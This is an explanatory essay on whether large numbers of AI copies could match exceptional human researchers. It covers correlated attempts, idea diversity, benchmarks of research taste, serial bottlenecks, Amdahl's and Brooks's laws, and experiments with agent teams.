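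Some problems were never solved. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, solved none of a set of competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a similar test on FrontierMath, the institute's benchmark of very hard mathematics. GPT-5 had failed to solve ten problems in 32 runs, and another 100 attempts at each produced no solution. Any one of these problems could still have a p (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) of about 2%, but the result rules out many such problems needing only some more tries.

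Stronger models have moved the boundary since then. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and that ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together also solved 38%. Matching one run of the stronger model with only ten is a good result for the weaker model, though the gap in ability between two versions of GPT-5.4 is presumably small.

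### When every copy has the same blind spots

The best of a million independent competent attempts will be, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. But suppose half the variance in quality is common to all the copies, because they look at any given problem in the same helpful or unhelpful way. Only the other half varies between attempts, with a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71. The best of a million attempts will then be only 0.71 × 4.9, or about 3.4, above the level set by the shared part. With a billion attempts the figure rises to 4.3, which is still below the 4.9 for a million independent attempts.

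The comparison with the 40-year career also changes. An exceptional researcher's attempts resemble one another too, so it is fair to split her variance in the same way. The gap of 2 between her average and the copies' average is now 2.8 times the spread of the part that varies between attempts. Suppose the shared part is average for both sides on a given problem, and the bar is again set so that she can expect one success in a career. Half a million copies would then need nearly 190 years to expect one success, instead of the one year they needed in the earlier comparison.

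People disagree about whether sameness matters this much in real research. Suppose a laboratory could either make a thousand copies of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher, or hire a thousand different people. Dai's argument for cloning von Neumann favors the copies, because each new hire will tend to be weaker than the last, while each copy would be as capable as Ava. The copies would start with identical training and ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as people do. The argument against copying is that a laboratory staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots and nobody to notice them. Much scientific progress has come from people with different backgrounds arguing with each other.

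The normal model suggests that each side is right for a different number of attempts. If Ava's attempts average +1 with half their variance shared, and the hires' attempts average 0 with none shared, the best of ten is about 2.1 for Ava and 1.5 for the hires. With a thousand attempts each, they are about level at 3.3 and 3.2, and with a million, the hires lead by 4.9 to 4.4. Copying a good person therefore helps at first, but the advantage over the hires shrinks and then reverses as attempts are added. Economic models of research also discount added headcount, partly because people duplicate each other's work. Copies of someone of median ability would be as alike as Ava's but would lack her higher average.

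### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known formal case for diversity in problem-solving groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs search for a high value. Each program has three step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves when it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The next program in the team continues from that point. Hong and Page tested every program alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team's final value was about 2 higher, because the best programs had similar steps and stopped at the same points.

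They also offered a theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group from a large enough pool will outperform a group of the pool's best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and had almost no content once repaired. The theorem assumes that whenever an answer falls short of the best, some solver in the pool can improve on it. A big enough random group will include all these solvers, so it can't get stuck before reaching the best answer. The pool is also so large that it contains many copies of each type of solver, so the group of "best individuals" consists of copies of a single solver, which can't improve on one another's answers. Thompson thought the simulation mostly illustrated the known usefulness of randomness in search, and that none of this work supported conclusions about human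 teams.

Her objection seems right as a criticism of the slogan that diversity beats ability. But the peculiar case she exposed, a group made up of one solver repeated, is the ordinary case for AI workforces, because developers create them by copying a model. The other half of her objection should worry anyone who hopes to fix this by making the copies different. The diverse group wins because the theorem assumes that someone in it can always take the next step, and that assumption is in doubt for a discovery that has so far needed a genius.

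### How alike are the copies?

Copies of a language model do not usually give identical answers, because the program chooses each word partly at random. On a given problem, one copy's success is also nearly independent of another's. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems, repeated in five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed from session to session. But the attempts drew on the same few answers, with only about thirteen different ones among the 256 attempts at a typical problem.

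A formula from survey statistics, often cited on this question, treats n observations with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to attempts at a problem, as a rough guide. Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for attempts pooled across a whole benchmark, and at 0.5 a million attempts would be equivalent to about two independent ones. But they point out that this ceiling limits how accurately repeated attempts can estimate a model's average score. The chance of finding a solution still rises with more attempts, as long as p is above zero. Also, most of the measured correlation arises because some problems are harder than others, and many of the harder ones would be hard for a varied group of people too.

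Open-ended questions are a better test of whether copies share a way of thinking. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 such questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses from each model to each question. The researchers converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

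Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated questions, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also had no human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set for three prompts, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of it. They do not claim that models are diverse. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. People have used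 that metaphor since Heraclitus, so without reliable human data it's hard to say how much of this repetition is a fault in the models.

The evidence closest to research is less ambiguous. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reconstructs what was known before a real paper appeared, asks a model for an idea based on it, and compares that idea with what the human researchers did. Across model families and scientific fields, the models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and were concentrated on combining existing work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and found only about 200 that were not near-duplicates. It also used a similarity cutoff of 0.8, although with a different measuring model, so the true number of distinct ideas may have been higher.

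A developer could mix models from several companies, but those models may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs did so about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the more accurate the two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A workforce of the best available models may therefore be less varied than one of mediocre models.

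### Making the copies differ

The simplest remedy is to give the copies different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the spread of the responses more than tripled. Among responses that could be classified, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that may be due to chance. Much of the added variety was probably in how the responses were worded rather than in their ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, that different ways of asking for product ideas produced lists with little overlap, but it warns that variety is easy to get by accepting worse ideas.

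Making more attempts can help even if the copies think alike, at least in a field where an ordinary person can think of a useful idea in a few minutes. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for products that would sell to students for under $50. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth by people's stated willingness to buy, but they were less novel and more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. When Ulrich generated many more AI ideas, which cost almost nothing, their coverage of the range of possible products approached the human level.

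A developer can also deliberately make the attempts overlap less. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) does this by coordinating the random choices behind the attempts instead of making them independently. It reaches the same success rate with 25% to 47% fewer attempts, which is equivalent to having up to about twice as many copies. But each attempt still comes from the same model with the same probabilities, so a solution that the model has zero probability of producing will still never appear.

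Changing those probabilities requires more training, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed at the first attempt. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models without this training already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, and that reinforcement learning did not widen the set of problems they could solve. That would support the proposal to rely on imitation, because models would already have learned from imitation whatever the later training brings out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning did let a model solve new problems in a type of logic puzzle, though not consistently in mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026),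 on one class of tasks that needed tools, the reinforcement-trained model was slightly worse with one attempt but four percentage points better with 64.

Some training methods address this problem directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards a model for the best of several attempts instead of the usual average, which preserves variety and solves more problems. For problems where every attempt fails, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a teacher's guidance on a few selected examples until some attempts succeed and ordinary training can take over. This works because the teacher supplies something missing from the model's own attempts, but there may be no such teacher at the edge of human knowledge.

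### Averaging out the crowd's mistakes

Large numbers can also help earlier, during training, because an imitation learner copies many people at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks to predict the next move in human chess games. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and it reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% of the points in a match.

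The explanation is a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choices. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the right move and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A network that reproduces these proportions plays the right move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is the right one, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

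Voting works only if the players' mistakes differ. A network trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, probably because stronger players' moves vary less. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect by making the mistakes independent. They trained a language model on the statements of 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But they note that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions. They also describe how a model could answer a question that no single expert could, by combining facts from different experts.

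An imitation learner trained on median researchers might therefore be better than any of them, because it could make fewer slips and know more fields. But Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model can find new solutions that a human expert could not. If only one player in a thousand sees a brilliant move, voting removes it along with the blunders.

The method also conflicts with running many parallel attempts. A temperature near zero makes each copy more reliable by making every copy do the same thing, so a million copies would repeat the same attempt. A higher temperature restores the variety that makes many attempts useful, but it also restores the crowd's mistakes.

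## Can the copies tell which of their ideas is the good one?

If a developer asked a million copies for one idea each, one of the ideas might be as good as anything a genius would produce, but someone would have to find it among the other 999,999. A person who spent ten minutes on each idea would need 83 working years to assess them all, so the copies would have to do most of the sorting themselves. That requires research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

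### When checking is cheap

Some fields have a check that makes taste unnecessary at this stage. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker will accept or reject each step. A programmer who wants faster code can run each candidate and time it. With a check like that, a million attempts help as much as the formula for repeated attempts implies, because the failures use up only computation. Even then, a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem is true, not that it was worth proving.

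Most research has no such check. In the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, two people work on a safety project for four months with up to $120,000 of computing between them. Testing a million ideas that way would cost up to $120 billion in computing alone. Even a finished experiment may not settle some questions, such as whether a more advanced AI would deceive its developers.

Ideas can be made easier to check. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write research proposals that each stated in advance which result would prove it wrong. This makes a proposal easier to compare with its rivals and harder to defend if that result occurs, but somebody still has to decide which tests to run.

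### The cost of a fallible judge

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge gives each idea a score that has a correlation of r with its true quality. A perfect judge has r = 1, and one who guesses has r = 0. An idea that scores z standard deviations above average is, on average, only rz above average in quality, because part of any very high score is the judge's error. The judge picks the idea with the highest score, so

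expected quality of the pick = r × expected quality of the true best.

The best idea from a million similar copies was, on average, 3.4 standard deviations above the level set by what the copies share. At r = 0.5, the idea the judge picks will average only 1.7. A perfect judge could do as well with about 15 independent attempts. In the earlier illustration, an exceptional researcher's average idea was at +2, so a million copies with this judge would produce an idea slightly worse than her typical one.

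More attempts help very little. Going from a million copies to a billion would raise the pick from 1.7 to just over 2.1, and raising r from 0.5 to 0.63 would have the same effect with only a million copies.

The copies could also average their scores. If each copy's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and their errors were independent, the average of ten copies' scores would have a correlation of 0.88. But if half the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the correlation can't exceed 0.63, however many copies are used. Copies of one model probably share much of their error, since they have the same knowledge.

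A judge's weakness matters much less if a reliable test can follow. Suppose the judge with r = 0.5 picks a shortlist from the million ideas, and experiments then identify the best idea on it. The average result is about 2.5 with a shortlist of ten and about 3.2 with a shortlist of 1,000, nearly the full 3.4. At the fellowship's rates, the computing for 1,000 projects would cost $120 million, which a large AI company could afford. Poor judgment is therefore most damaging where no reliable test exists or where each test is very expensive.

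All this assumes that the judge is as accurate about the very best ideas as about ordinary ones. A judge who distrusts anything unfamiliar will judge the ideas that matter most less accurately than r indicates.

### The TASTE benchmark

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark consists of pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which one an experienced researcher preferred. They built it in several steps:

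1. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship and had the model Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. After some editing and additions, this left 45 questions.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals for each question, and a filtering process kept three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
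4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well experts would do by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, then Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest model got 41%, and Baig and colleagues count every model except Fable 5 as within the range of chance.

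Even Fable 5's lead is weak evidence. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The models' answers are not independent, which makes a lucky high score somewhat less likely, but the pairs aren't independent either, because they are built from only 50 proposals. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released six weeks after Fable 5, scored 51%.

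The benchmark also doesn't show how good the human judges are. Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised judgements was 49%. It reached 68% only for the small share of revised judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, and was higher still where the scores were far apart. So the 77% describes fairly easy cases. It also depends on which pairs the limit of ten removed, and other choices would have given between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

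In 17% of the disputes, one researcher had simply misread the proposal. But more careful reading would not resolve the 23% in which the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which seems too little for a considered opinion.

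If we nevertheless assume that the labels are correct and the pairs are typical, we can convert these percentages into values of r. On the bell-curve model, a judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so an accuracy of 77% corresponds to r = 0.75 and 60% to r = 0.31. With Fable 5 as the judge, the pick from a million similar copies would average about 1.1, roughly what a perfect judge would get from four or five independent attempts. This probably overstates Fable 5's ability, because pairs with a clear winner are easier to judge than random ones.

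Some of the models' errors may be easy to fix. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of the pairs whose proposals answered the same question when it was shown that question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although their instructions said not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Baig and colleagues also asked the models separately which proposal was more novel. The answers matched the researchers' preferences fairly well but had almost no connection with the models' own preferences, so the models apparently had useful information that they did not use.

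In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also had a model write 40 proposals, picked the two they thought best, and entered them in the first round of the fellowship's real selection process without revealing their origin. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Safety researchers had picked both, so the result is as much a warning about human taste as about the model's.

### Citations as a measure of good taste

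Asking experts to judge research ideas is slow, and they disagree, so Parv Mahajan and two co-authors used citations instead in *TastyBench* (2025). They collected papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept the 38 that proposed new training methods for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. They then gave models short descriptions of the ideas in two papers, without the results, and asked which project a researcher should pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the ranking. They did little better when asked directly which paper would gain citations faster.

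Citations record which ideas other researchers found useful, without requiring a panel of raters to agree. But a paper may also gain citations because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power, and a short description of the idea shows neither. All 38 papers had come out and attracted at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. It also favours methods that others can adopt at once, whereas an idea that changes a field may take years to catch on. Nobody measured how well people do at the same task. Mahajan and his co-authors conclude only that the models do not have superhuman taste, and they decline to call it worse than human. That caution seems right, and the models tested are now about a year old.

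### Agents choosing among their own ideas

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a task closer to what a workforce of copies would do. Each model read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. A separate model then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, and three models assessed the results.

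The agents' first choice was the experiment that the assessors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. Taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, so the 38% may not reflect taste. The agents' first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. Kanke also asked models that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions to rank the experiments. On average, their top choice was a non-obvious extension of the paper less often than a random pick would have been. Filtering a million ideas through such judges could therefore remove the unusual ones, which are the reason for generating so many. The assessors were models too, and they also favoured obvious experiments, so human experts might have valued the choices differently.

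The copies' overlooked ideas may also include few good ones. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another, and making the population of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. A brilliant idea might match no paper, so a mismatch alone proves little. But when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing their origin, they gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. Some experts may have failed to recognise a good idea, but on this evidence most of the unusual proposals were weak.

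### Can long deliberation make up for weak taste?

A copy can think about a choice for much longer than a busy researcher would, and thinking takes fewer resources than running experiments. A copy with mediocre instincts might therefore make good decisions by working through the consequences of each option.

On the TASTE benchmark, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. When it had to score proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. This is the best evidence for the hope that more reasoning improves judgement, but no other tested model gained in both settings. A reader objected that the models had not discussed their judgements. The benchmark's creator replied that a good reasoning model should use its thinking time better than a scripted discussion would, but expected that some way of organising the models' work could raise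 the scores. The reader still wondered whether the models needed to debate one another.

Kanke's results are less encouraging. The agents studied the paper and its code and searched the literature before forecasting whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, were about as accurate. The average of six different models' forecasts was no more accurate than the best model's forecasts alone.

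The essay *You can't skip exploration* argues that people acquire taste, a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, separately in each field by running experiments there. Careful reasoning can improve a proposal, but the reasoner needs some sense of what a good proposal looks like to know which changes are improvements. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* makes the related point that exploration helps when it improves a system's internal evaluator faster than the evaluator's errors compound. If this is right, deliberation can improve decent taste but can't replace it. Very fast copies might still make a lot of progress by deliberating far more than any person could, but nobody has tested this at anything like the scale the proposal assumes.

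An imitation learner would start with the taste reflected in its training data, so one trained on ordinary professional work would start with the taste of a competent researcher. *You can't skip exploration* suggests that laboratory notes and expert interviews could supply some of what published papers leave out, though people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it.

Models can also learn to judge ideas from past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each labeled with the higher scorer, and trained small models to predict the winner. This kind of data can teach a model which method will do better on a given test, but not which tests are worth doing well on. The TASTE creator expects models to get much better at judging research with clear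 measurements, because developers can train them on it, but is unsure how much of that skill will carry over to research without such measurements.

Copies could also pool what they learn from experiments. Kanke's small experiments cost about three dollars each to propose and run, and a typical one took twelve minutes to implement. Ten thousand copies could run one each and share the results, giving all of them more feedback in an afternoon than a person gets in a career. But this would teach them only about questions that a small experiment can answer. If it takes five years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, a developer can try many directions at once but must still wait five years to learn which ones were worthwhile.

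## What does thinking faster add that more copies cannot?

In a treasure hunt with 200 riddles, solving each riddle reveals where the next one is hidden. One person who needs an hour per riddle finishes in 200 hours. Fifty people might solve a hard riddle a little sooner, but they can't work on different riddles at the same time, because nobody can read riddle 80 until someone has solved riddle 79. One person who thinks and moves 50 times faster finishes in four hours. This is serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before, so more workers can shorten it only by speeding up individual steps.

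Much research is like this. A mathematician often can't tell which lemma to try next until the last one has worked or failed. A researcher working at 50 times human speed can also do most of what 50 people do by taking their tasks in turn, without having to coordinate a team.

AI developers may have to choose between faster thinking and more copies, since the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Which is more useful depends on how much of research must be done one step after another.

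### Does science grow with time or with people?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats time, meaning the ability of events to happen one after another, as an economic resource. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. Intel had not tried to bring out new chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff, and Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, noted that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

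Yudkowsky's example of numbers against ability is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky thinks the numbers did help, because the team played far better than its best members could have alone. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which he says weakens the evidence substantially.

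He adds that AIs in the team's position could have copied their best player's skill to everyone else. But identical copies of a competent researcher would have no better member to copy from, at least until one of them learned something the others hadn't.

He argues more broadly that science scales better with time than with population. He writes that an extra decade "seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet as far as he can tell, progress was not much greater between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance, and he has no measure of progress to support this impression.

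Yudkowsky considers several explanations for why scientific progress hasn't kept pace with the number of scientists. Science may depend on a long chain of discoveries, so that a field which already has its best people on its most important problems can't use any more. Or problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add people. In either case copies might add little, because human scientists would already be dividing the work about as well as anyone could. But he favours the explanation that human institutions are mostly at fault, and doesn't think the serial nature of discovery accounts for most of the pattern. Perhaps an old generation has to retire before a new idea is accepted, or perhaps universities know how to produce PhDs but not scientists. AI copies might escape some of these problems.

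### Or are the problems getting harder?

A forum reply from the same year, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, accepts that extra time helps research more than extra people do, but doubts that extra people add as little as Yudkowsky thinks. It treats Intel as typical in adding researchers because each generation of chips is harder to develop than the last. As evidence it cites the Manhattan Project, which took more than 100,000 people, and the near disappearance of single-author papers. These examples show that much modern research needs many people, but not how much sooner it would finish with twice as many.

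*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) cites evidence that neither computer chips nor the wider economy could keep improving at the same percentage rate with a fixed research effort. This fits the idea that problems get harder. But such estimates usually compare growth with the number of researchers, and a serial bottleneck could also keep progress steady as that number rises.

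The two explanations predict very different results from a sudden increase in the workforce. Suppose the effort needed for a year's worth of progress doubles with every ten years' worth, and the workforce has so far grown just fast enough to keep progress steady. If copies then make the workforce 1,000 times larger, and the work divides perfectly, the first year brings about 61 years' worth of progress and the second only about ten more. In this case, extra speed helps no more than the same increase in numbers. But if progress is limited by steps that must be done one after another, the larger workforce still makes one year's progress in a year, while researchers who think 50 times faster could make up to 50. No field has gone through a change of this size, so we can't tell from history which prediction is closer.

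### What waiting does to a fast researcher

Faster thinking doesn't speed up an experiment that is already running. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the general limit in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think 100 times faster would finish in 20.8 days, a speedup of about 4.8. Even infinitely fast thought would give a speedup of only 5. With thinking 100 times faster, halving the waiting time would cut the project to 10.8 days, so shortening the experiments would then help more than speeding up thought further.

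The same formula applies to extra workers, but they speed up only the part of the work that they can share. Suppose that 50 of the 80 days of thinking are serial and the other 30 divide perfectly:

| Workforce | Waiting | Serial thinking | Divisible thinking | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 copies at human speed | 20 | 50 | 0.3 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
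| One researcher at 100 times the speed | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 copies at 100 times the speed | 20 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 20.5 | 4.9 |

The formula applies to finishing one fixed job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts this with Gustafson's law, under which extra workers can take on more jobs in the same time even if they can't finish any one of them sooner. A fast researcher can likewise start a second project while the first one waits. This raises total output but doesn't speed up the one discovery a field is waiting for.

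### Which fields wait the most?

Pure mathematicians spend the least time waiting, because most of their work needs only thought. Researchers in drug development and particle physics wait the most. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the speed of astronomers would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Machine learning falls in between. A two-month training run still takes two months however fast the researchers think, although they can do much of their work on small models that train in hours.

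Yudkowsky uses laboratory closing times as a rough test of whether people or equipment limit the pace of research. Physicists schedule every minute on an accelerator, but most laboratories shut overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that people are the limit there. However, the test only measures how long instruments sit idle when researchers work at human speed. A laboratory that uses its instruments for eight hours a day can go about three times faster before they are running around the clock, so researchers who think 100 times faster would mostly be waiting for the instruments.

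Jones's paper quantifies this with a model in which weak links limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, and machines, materials and buildings make up the rest. If the machines' share of the work became infinitely productive while people still did everything else, progress per dollar would be 2.25 times as high, because removing a third of the work gives a speedup of 1.5, and spending the money saved on the other two-thirds makes that work go 1.5 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of people's tasks, again with unlimited skill, progress per dollar could be at most 4 times as high. If it took over 90% of those tasks, the limit would be 225 times.

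In Jones's model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, as long as people still do a large share. This result depends heavily on the weak-link assumption, whose main support comes from studies of how people combine in research teams, not machines. Jones also observes that a computer now runs in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

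### Can better planning shorten the wait?

Many copies can reduce waiting by running experiments before they know which ones they will need. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each a one-month experiment with two possible results, and each result determines the next experiment. Running them in order takes 20 experiments and 20 months. If the team instead runs the next experiment and both of its possible successors each month, it covers two stages a month and finishes in ten months with 30 experiments. Covering all 20 stages in a single month would take 1,048,575 experiments. Running experiments ahead is therefore practical for a stage or two but impractical for a long chain, unless the researchers can predict most of the results.

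Yudkowsky compares fast thinkers to a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection. He expects them to draw every inference they can from existing data and look for the quickest way to build faster instruments, rather than just wait. Using protein folding as an example, he wrote that if somebody could predict a protein's structure by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program now predicts many structures well, but no such nanotechnology has followed. This doesn't refute him, because no superintelligence was there to exploit the result, but in this case removing one bottleneck left others in place.

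Exceptional researchers also have to wait for trials to finish. In a field where most of the time is spent waiting for results, their advantage is largely that they choose better experiments and so need fewer. Competent copies can partly make up for this where experiments are cheap and can run in parallel, but much less where each one takes years and the next depends on its result.

### Brooks's law

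Even when work can be divided, the workers have to keep one another informed. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who are already busiest, somebody has to divide the work again, and there are more people to talk to. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for a team of five, 1,225 for 50 and 499,500 for 1,000. A hierarchy in which each person below the top reports to one manager needs only n − 1 links, but then information has to pass through a few managers.

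A new copy needs no training to join a project, because a developer can start it from the same written record as a copy already at work. But once two copies work on different parts of the project, each has information that the other lacks. At present they mostly share it in words, and reading them takes time and fills the context window. Copies can also overwrite or repeat each other's work. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for such losses by adding an efficiency term to Amdahl's formula, which keeps the speedup of an agent team strictly below the classical limit.

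In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications from one to 32. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. This is weak evidence about the best team size, because tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the software or how soon it was ready. They also tried a remedy Brooks had proposed, a "surgical team" of specialists around one coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality with about as many tokens as rival systems, but took longer.

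### What happens when AI agents work in teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. The teams did programming jobs with 20 parts each, which were assigned in advance. In one version 18 parts were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. Adding agents sped up the first version most and the third almost not at all. Even on the first, the typical speedup was about 2.2, while Amdahl's limit for five agents is about 3.6.

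*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with a single agent and with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations. The tools and instructions stayed the same, and each team shared roughly the computing budget that a single agent had to itself.

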